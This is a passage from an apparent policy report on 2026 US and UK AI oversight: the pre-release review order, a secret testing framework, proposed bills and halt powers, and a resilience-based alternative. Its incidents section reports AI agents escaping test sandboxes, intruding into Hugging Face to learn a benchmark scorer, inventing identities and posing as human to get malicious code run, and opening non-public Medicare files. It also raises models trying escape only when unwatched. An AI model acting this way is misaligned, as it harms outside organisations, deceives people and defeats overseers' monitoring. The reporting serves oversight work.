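*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark is a firmer basis for reviewing models than anything in Biden's order, because a compulsory system would also need a benchmark. That seems right about the design, but outsiders can't tell whether the actual benchmark is any good.

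### Voluntary review and compulsory controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a law institute, described a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress says the controls forced both models out of public access.

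On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement with "Bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar complaint on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Both infer a system from two cases, neither of which used the order's own procedure, because officials had until August to design it. Still, a company that had just seen a competitor lose access to its customers would hesitate to refuse a request.

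The order's bar on licensing didn't prevent any of this. It covers only what "this section" authorises, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the bar didn't affect export controls. Just Security points out that Trump couldn't lawfully have created a licensing scheme without authority from Congress anyway.

The most serious objection to early access is political, because an administration that decides when a company may sell its product can ask for favours in return. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned before the order that officials might begin with reasonable conditions and later try to control what a model says. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the choice of trusted partners could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon was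 in court with one such company at the time. The Center for American Progress offers a partisan example, in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee.

Nobody has shown that officials have used the review this way. The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. Anthropic, which had the most reason for suspicion, called the June order an important step. But the lack of proven abuse is weak reassurance when the choices are secret and the order contains no criteria for selecting a partner.

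The critics mostly want better rules rather than an end to early access. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote to overturn his decision. That is a more convincing answer to political misuse than repeating that the scheme is voluntary, because under a statute a company could argue in court that officials had broken the rules.

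### Delay and competition

One objection to review is that it delays useful products and helps foreign rivals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) judged that the June restrictions threatened to hand Chinese developers a victory in building competing models and selling them abroad.

If a company's new model would otherwise stay ahead of its competitors for four months, a 90-day delay would use up about three-quarters of that period and a 30-day delay about a quarter. But if its American competitors all undergo the same review, the company's lead over them would hardly change. Customers would still wait longer, and developers outside the scheme would benefit because they face no delay, most obviously Chinese companies that publish their weights.

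The objection was stronger against 90 days than it is against 30, and GPT-5.6 was delayed by less than 30 days. Government testing can also run alongside work that a company would do before launch anyway. One contributor to the Institute for Security and Technology's collection gave the standard reply that people will adopt AI more readily if they trust it, just as brakes let a driver go faster. The US AI Safety Institute made a version of that argument in 2024. The argument is plausible for banks and hospitals, but nobody seems to have measured how much trust a secret review creates.

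Some in the industry were content with the order. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI companies, welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). OpenAI wanted more. On the day Trump signed the order, it called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suspects a mix of real concern and self-interest, since a rich company can absorb a compulsory review more easily than a small one and cheap Chinese models might not pass. That suspicion is fair, but it also weakens the claim that review must ruin the leading American companies.

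### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, citing three people familiar with the discussions.

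The framework remained secret into the autumn. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had yet to release it. On 13 October Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies sharing models with foreign governments (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). The last question mattered because the White House had reportedly just asked two companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers. The White House does not appear to have released a public version since.

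Tech Policy Press contrasts this secrecy with government reviews of drugs, vehicles and building projects, where some mix of published criteria, public comment and open records lets courts and journalists check officials' decisions later. Secrecy also affects competition, because a small developer that can't read the rules can't tell whether its next model will fall under them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

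The NSA has the same reason to classify its benchmark as Britain's institute has to keep its riskiest questions secret, and criminals could also learn from a leak which attacks worry the agency most. But those reasons don't justify keeping the review procedure secret, because officials could publish how long a review takes, who can be a trusted partner and how a company can appeal without revealing any test questions.

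The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres funded by the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the classified benchmark. The NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they receive no income from the developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would guard well against technical error and the companies' influence, but less well against pressure from the administration, because the centres depend on the Pentagon for much of their work.

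### Risks beyond hacking

A model that was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, even if it could help someone make a pathogen or was good at deceiving its operators. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says that, judging from what has leaked, the framework doesn't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. Biden's order included some of the concerns the framework leaves out.

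The narrow test is more defensible than critics allow. After Mythos Preview, the evidence of danger was strongest in hacking. A short head start is also most useful there, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that a hospital can install within a month. Early access to a model with dangerous biological knowledge would be useful mainly for strengthening its safeguards or arguing against its release, and the order doesn't let officials require either. Leading models also tend to improve in several fields together, so a threshold for hacking may well catch most of the models that are worrying for other reasons.

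But bringing a model under the order is only useful if someone then runs the right tests. The order doesn't direct the agencies to test a covered model for anything except hacking. The Commerce Department's small centre is responsible for the other tests, under its separate agreements with developers. The order also counts its 30 days from release to partners, so a model that a company uses only internally could stay outside the process indefinitely.

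### A centre with $10 million a year

The centre that Biden's administration founded has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* puts the centre's full-time staff at 20 to 30. It doubts that the centre and CISA, which has shrunk from 3,400 people to 2,200, have the capacity for such short reviews.

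Its workload would strain even a much larger body. It has testing agreements with five of the biggest developers and a role in the new framework, in addition to its work on standards and foreign models. If each of those five companies released four major models a year, spending the whole budget on testing them would provide $500,000 per model, including salaries and computing. A month is also too short for an experiment like the 2025 laboratory trial of beginners, which took a whole summer, though it is long enough for automated tests.

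The NSA is far larger and leads the work on hacking, so the centre's small budget probably does the least harm there. It matters more for biological weapons and loss of control, where the order gives the centre no such partner. The budget is also tiny compared with the potential losses. Even ten times as much funding would pay for itself if it prevented one $10 billion attack in a hundred years.

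Besides its money problems, the centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April, the month of the Mythos announcement, the administration hired a new one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order. Congress began asking about the pause in August, but the reports had not resumed by November. During those months the public went without one of the few official sources on how the newest models performed, and outside researchers could not check the centre's findings for mistakes.

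By October the body had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a report by The Information that the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials closer to the president's advisers. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office.

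Supporters think this could bring the centre influence and perhaps money. Britain has likewise moved its institute nearer to the prime minister. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Publishing the centre's reports, rather than sending them confidentially to a White House office, would help settle the argument, because outsiders could compare them with what the administration does next.

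The administration has meanwhile encouraged companies to arrange their own checks. Those that signed its voluntary accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. The most persuasive answer is still that the government has classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But an American developer can currently decline the government's tests, just as it can dismiss an auditor, if it is willing to risk the consequences.

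## The AI agent incidents of mid-2026 and the public bodies proposed in response

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task with little supervision. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered, or tried to enter, other organisations' computer systems without being asked to. No deaths or very large losses followed. But the incidents gave politicians in London and Washington a concrete reason to propose compulsory rules, in some cases with a power to halt a model, which the American order of June had not created.

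### Four incidents

The first case to become public involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability when agents escaped the test environment and retrieved the benchmark's answers from Hugging Face. The Indian Express relayed OpenAI's early account, which mentioned two agents and a controlled setting. METR investigated independently and reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had been running and about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

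Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs on its own models. It found three in which a model had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained access to a real organisation's systems. It blamed badly configured environments and paused those tests while it added safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed the third case in early August. It had found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website. The institute wrote that some agents had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that the actions failed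 and the institute had stopped them quickly.

The fourth case was the last to become public, although it happened before the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider compromise.

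| Incident | Who detected it | When government learned | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | From these public disclosures at the latest | Intrusion into a company's systems |
| Anthropic's three cases, from April | Anthropic, by searching old records | By 30 July at the latest, when Anthropic made them public | Intrusion into three organisations' systems |
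| The British institute's tests | The institute's own staff | As soon as they noticed, since the institute is part of government | None known, as the actions failed |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September | Non-public files opened, but no medical records as far as is known |

MeriTalk (2026) cites a New York Times report of another case, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

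People discovered the incidents quickly when someone was monitoring the affected system or the agent itself. Hugging Face noticed intruders within days, and the institute's testers saw what their agents were doing as it happened. Discovery took months when it depended on a developer reviewing what its agents had done.

### The Medicare delay

The Australian government learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened on 18 June. OpenAI became aware of it in August, 44 to 74 days after the access, and told the government 10 to 40 days later. So at least half of the delay came before the company knew about the access.

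That limits what a reporting deadline can do, because the deadline is usually counted from when a company discovers an incident. If a law had given OpenAI 72 hours to report, the government would have heard between 47 and 77 days after the access. Under California's usual 15-day deadline, it might have heard as many as 89 days after the access, later than it did.

Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, argued in Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would achieve little unless companies also monitored what their agents do while running, "so that incidents can be caught when they happen, and not weeks later". As a security executive, he has an obvious interest in more monitoring, but the Medicare dates support his argument.

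A deadline is still worth having, because during the 10 to 40 days officials responsible for the portal could not close the gap, look for other intrusions or warn anyone whose information was at risk. Some of that time may reasonably have gone to establishing the facts.

### Near misses as evidence

None of these incidents was close to the scale that legislators call catastrophic. The law firm Baker Botts observed in November, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that the incidents disclosed by leading developers had involved no damage over $1 billion and no widespread deaths.

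Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups drew a much stronger conclusion. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, they said it should now be clear that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The incidents show that agents did things nobody had asked for, sometimes by deceiving people, and that developers could take months to notice, but they don't establish risks of that scale. The groups mainly demanded that government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. The unexpected behaviour and late reporting alone can support that demand, much as the argument from speed doesn't depend on a risk of extinction.

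Officials also learn more from a near miss if they know why it wasn't worse. In the British tests, the agents' actions failed and staff intervened, which is some evidence that supervision works. In the Australian Medicare case, nobody has described a safeguard that stopped the agent once it had access, so the harm may have been small only because of which files it happened to open.

Near-miss counts are hard to compare when organisations define near misses differently. The institute found unsanctioned actions, including failed ones, in about 8 per cent of its runs, while Anthropic found successful intrusions into real organisations in roughly one run in 47,000. Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of cases, so better behaviour in Anthropic's tests can't be the main reason for the nearly 4,000-fold gap. If two companies reported near misses to a regulator using such different definitions, the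 one that looked harder and defined them more broadly would appear far more dangerous.

Even at the lower rate of one in 47,000, ten million agent tasks would produce about 210 intrusions a day if they were run daily. The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, since most customers don't ask for a hacking exercise, but the data needed to check this are in the developers' own records. This is a good argument for requiring developers to report how many tasks their agents ran as well as how many went wrong.

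### Risks created by testing

Three of the four incidents arose from tests of hacking ability. This is awkward for supporters of government testing, because a body that tests for dangerous behaviour can also cause it. Testers choose the most capable models, often remove safeguards, supply tools and tell the model to attack something. OpenAI said its agents had broader capabilities than usual because the exercise was meant to measure them. If the barriers around such a test fail, people who never agreed to take part suffer the consequences, and the testing body may then cite the accident as evidence that the public needs it.

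Narayan replied that finding new behaviour and sharing the results is "exactly what AISI was set up to do". He has a strong case on discovery. An agent that invents identities during a test might do the same for a paying customer, and it is better for a tester to see it first. The behaviour also seems not to be confined to hacking exercises, since the Medicare agent was looking up spending figures.

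Closing the public institutes would remove very little of the risk, because developers would still test their models' hacking ability. The British institute's disclosure covered 122 runs, while Anthropic alone had more than 141,000 to search.

The findings are valuable, but they don't justify weak containment. AI testers could match their barriers to the apparent danger, as the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 did. Testers could allow live internet access only where a test needs it and have someone able to stop the run. The drawback is that a sealed simulation is less realistic.

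The institute deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result about its own tests, but it shouldn't be the only body to investigate an accident it caused.

### Britain's October plans

Narayan announced the British response on 12 October, in the speech in which he said the institute was testing the latest models. The institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport to develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. According to the Tribune, the work would also cover how to support the people affected.

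He also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services from cyberattack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these would cover "loss-of-control" risks, the reporting of "serious incidents and near misses", and proper reviews of serious AI incidents. Near misses are the important addition because California's SB 53 leaves most of them out, and most of the 2026 incidents did little damage compared with what a similar agent might have done.

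Many of the details were still open when Narayan spoke. Swaelens said success would depend on which organisations the regime covers, what counts as "frontier" and how it defines an incident. If only operators of essential services have a duty to report, a water company will report an agent it finds in its network, but it can't report one that escaped from a developer's test and went somewhere else. To learn about that agent before it reaches anyone, the government would have to require the developer to report it.

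Companies disagreed about how far the government should go. Richard Wainwright of Okta, a software company, wanted ministers to consider kill switches, saying that everyone wants a "big red button" for rogue agents. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, welcomed incident reporting but warned against heavy-handed regulation. Narayan's announcements did not include a power to halt a model. He said developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he left that decision to them.

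### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration first responded to the summer's incidents by asking companies for promises. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, external audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as effectively letting the companies police themselves.

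On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now prefers for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force has 120 days to report to Trump, which means by 1 February 2027 if the count began on 4 October. According to the Hindustan Times, its charter requires it to examine whether the law should make AI developers notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Its report must also cover civil liberties and the possible effects of excessive regulation.

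Clayton seemed to favour compulsion on the first question. He said on 17 October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He also said that developers remain responsible when their agents act independently: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

The Force is a temporary task force that can only make recommendations. Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk, but both have inspectors and legal powers over the firms they supervise. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. The report due in February should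 give some indication of which, but a president can disregard it without explanation.

### Bills and drafts in Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, introduced on 23 July. The incidents made the bill more urgent but did not prompt it, since the two had published a broader draft in June, before any of the incidents became public. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte gives as his reason that AI is advancing rapidly and regulation has to keep up.

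The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would write and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks from internal use.
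- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also retain a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time.

The verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced its risks enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange test to give an auditor, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a larger chance of disaster than one that sells a modest product, even if the same people were exposed.

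The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control, and the bill's summary does not limit this to cases involving death or injury, as SB 53 does. A developer might therefore have to report an agent that escapes a test without hurting anyone. Under the bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a developer can excuse its model's help with a weapon by showing that the same information is available elsewhere, but the source can't be another AI model.

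The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes compulsory reporting of escapes but points out that a developer could report fewer of them either because it trained its model not to try to escape or because the model came to try only when nobody was watching. The two would look the same from outside. This is a weakness in any scheme that judges a company by its reported incidents, and a reason to combine reporting with independent tests.

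Anthropic has privately shown members of Congress a competing draft, the AEGIS Act. The bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, citing Politico, that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Like other auditors, these evaluators would still have an incentive to please their clients so that they are hired again.

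On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate plan of the same name.) According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power. Jacobs cited the incidents in arguing for it, complaining that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text.

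| Proposal and status, December 2026 | Body empowered | Trigger | Power to halt a model | Critics' case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British plans: announced in October, with details unsettled | The AI Security Institute and others, to design incident procedures | Serious incidents and near misses | None announced | Unclear which companies and events it would cover |
| White House accord: signed in September | None | None | None | Nobody can enforce it |
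| Super Intelligence Force: due to report about 1 February | A task force under the president | None | None | No backing from Congress |
| FRONTIER Act: introduced in July, now under revision | A new Under Secretary, and the Secretary of Commerce for emergencies | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, by the Secretary's order | A high threshold, and the July version overrides state laws |
| AEGIS Act: a private draft | Commerce Department | Imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Yes, but only a judge can order it | Weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and also overrides state laws |
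| SAFE AI Act: an outline | Not named in the announcement | "Serious and immediate danger" | Yes, in an emergency | Companies would still face differing state rules |

### Who could stop a model, and when

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then challenge the order in court. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

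If a provisional and a final order both ran their full terms, a model could stay off the market for 135 days before the first renewal. That is near the low end of the four to seven months that Britain's institute estimates open-weight models need to catch up in hacking. An order would allow time to repair software, but it wouldn't keep the hacking ability from spreading for long.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A judge is a useful check on an administration that might punish a company for political reasons, and courts can issue urgent orders within days. But officials who are still working out what a model can do might not have evidence ready for a court.

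The two texts would also limit other parts of government. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The company has an obvious interest in that clause because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But the clause would also address a fair complaint that officials in June used powers written for another purpose, with no clear way to appeal.

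The threshold is a harder problem. Both texts borrow their casualty and damage figures from California's SB 53, with small differences in wording, and none of the four incidents did harm on that scale. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the provisions with "actual teeth" apply only at the catastrophic level. The objection is a little too strong, because an impending risk is enough to trigger them, and a Secretary could infer from a near miss that something much worse was about to happen. But a cautious official might not do that, knowing that the company could contest the decision in court within weeks.

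Lowering the threshold to cover every misbehaving agent would be a mistake, because officials could then stop a model for opening a few files.

Lesser powers could fill the gap, such as the power to order a developer to fix its test environment or to keep an agent off the internet until the environment is fixed.

Other bills would act sooner or go further. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require the National Security Agency to review covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. The bill is much closer to licensing than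 the FRONTIER Act, and it would have the most effect on models that are dangerous on the day of release. It would do less about agents that escape during a developer's own tests, because those tests happen before the agency receives the model.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with that stage more directly. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI.

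Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. These proposals cover training and internal use, when most of the incidents happened. Casar replied that slowing down isn't enough.

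### State laws and the new Congress

Much of the argument in Washington is over whether federal law should override state AI laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised summary of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and allow more protective state laws to stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by 29 November. The SAFE AI outline also sets a federal minimum, while Anthropic's draft would override some state laws.

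The industry argues that companies need one set of rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued more persuasively at a panel on 1 December that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most. That argument is weaker against these bills than against AI laws in general, because the bills' main duties fall on companies with very large budgets.

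Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that states should stay free to respond to new risks. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him on a proposal to override state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The incidents partly support his view, since the July bill set out what developers should report before its drafters could have known about the Medicare case. A floor would let states react to such surprises, but someone would have to decide whether a state law counts as "more protective" if, for example, it requires faster reports about fewer kinds of incident.

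None of the federal proposals had become law by early December, and H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Lau and colleagues also cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

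Losing Trump's support could make a bill harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump has said that regulation must not stifle AI, but his task force is considering whether to recommend compulsory incident reports, the only element that all three main federal proposals share with the British plans.

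## A rival proposal: prepare to respond instead of trying to predict

Most of the 2026 plans would help government learn about dangerous models sooner. Some critics think a country does better to limit the damage from any shock than to try to predict the next one, because they expect AI to keep surprising governments however many tests officials run.

Forecasters' errors are one argument for this view. Another is that officials can foresee an ability correctly and still misjudge the harm. They might know when a model will write convincing prose, for example, but not whether people will use it for fraud, propaganda or homework. A body that works from a list of dangers hires specialists in those dangers and builds tests for them, so it is poorly equipped to notice others. Money spent preparing for the wrong danger is also mostly wasted, whereas a hospital's backup system is useful after a cyberattack,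 a flood or an ordinary software fault.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this argument is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that may escape human control, along with the drastic policies based on it.

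They expect AI to change society over decades, because models can improve much faster than organisations change how they work. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

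Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

This argument works well for employers and hospitals but badly for criminals, who can adopt new tools without a procurement committee's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026. For deliberate misuse, they rely instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

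Critics dispute the slow timetable, including the forecasters behind AI 2027, who make their case in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But someone can reject the timetable and still want resilience. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the pair's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is abnormal, since defenders would then need even more to keep up with attackers.

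### Probabilities and the measures they would replace

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that estimates of the chance of catastrophe cannot guide policy. A car insurer can calculate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate it from the exact rules. For an AI catastrophe there is neither a record nor a precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by factors of ten or more. Nobody can reliably value the benefits lost to a restriction either, and a restriction might even increase the danger.

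This is a good reason not to base a licensing law on such a number. It is a weaker objection to testing institutes, which mostly report what a model did in a test. Refusing to estimate a danger doesn't avoid judging it, because a ministry that spends nothing on a danger is treating it as unlikely or unimportant.

The pair want defences to stop attacks at the point where they do harm. A model that someone asks for a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter or a browser can still block the fraud. They recommend four kinds of resilience measure:

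- **Protecting institutions** that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building capacity**, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, and technical expertise in government.
- **Adding direct protections**, including early warning systems, reports of harm, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- **Dispersing control**, by encouraging competition and open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one.

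They think everything except dispersing control would help no matter what AI turns out to be. Dispersing control could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, so they advise governments to disperse control cautiously and be ready to change course.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2026

The May essay came out six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic shared that model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which Narayanan and Kapoor called important but insufficient because schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies would still be poorly defended. They thought the American order on early access, then only a rumour, was fairly mild and could give defenders more time if officials carried it out well.

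They objected to "extraordinary" interventions, meaning those that act on merely anticipated harm, burden someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 arguably had all three, whereas the EU's power to withdraw a model at least came from an ordinary law.

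They also warned that effective limits on dangerous models would keep expanding, first to open models and eventually to what researchers may publish. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software through export controls but later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking. This comparison makes their argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because encryption mainly protects people, while a model that is good at hacking helps both attackers and defenders.

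At a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through AI that improves itself (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). METR's finding in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is not such a discontinuity, but it makes the exception harder to ignore. Partly to gather evidence about self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor started a research organisation that month with Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on the California report. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), said that resilience "must become central".

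*At a glance*, the pair's list of their main essays up to August, includes no title that refers to that summer's agent incidents. Those incidents are awkward for the pair's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, because a developer was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, which supports their emphasis on well-defended targets.

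### Planning by capability

Resilience could mean funding almost anything, so ministers need a way to choose what to fund. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes one.

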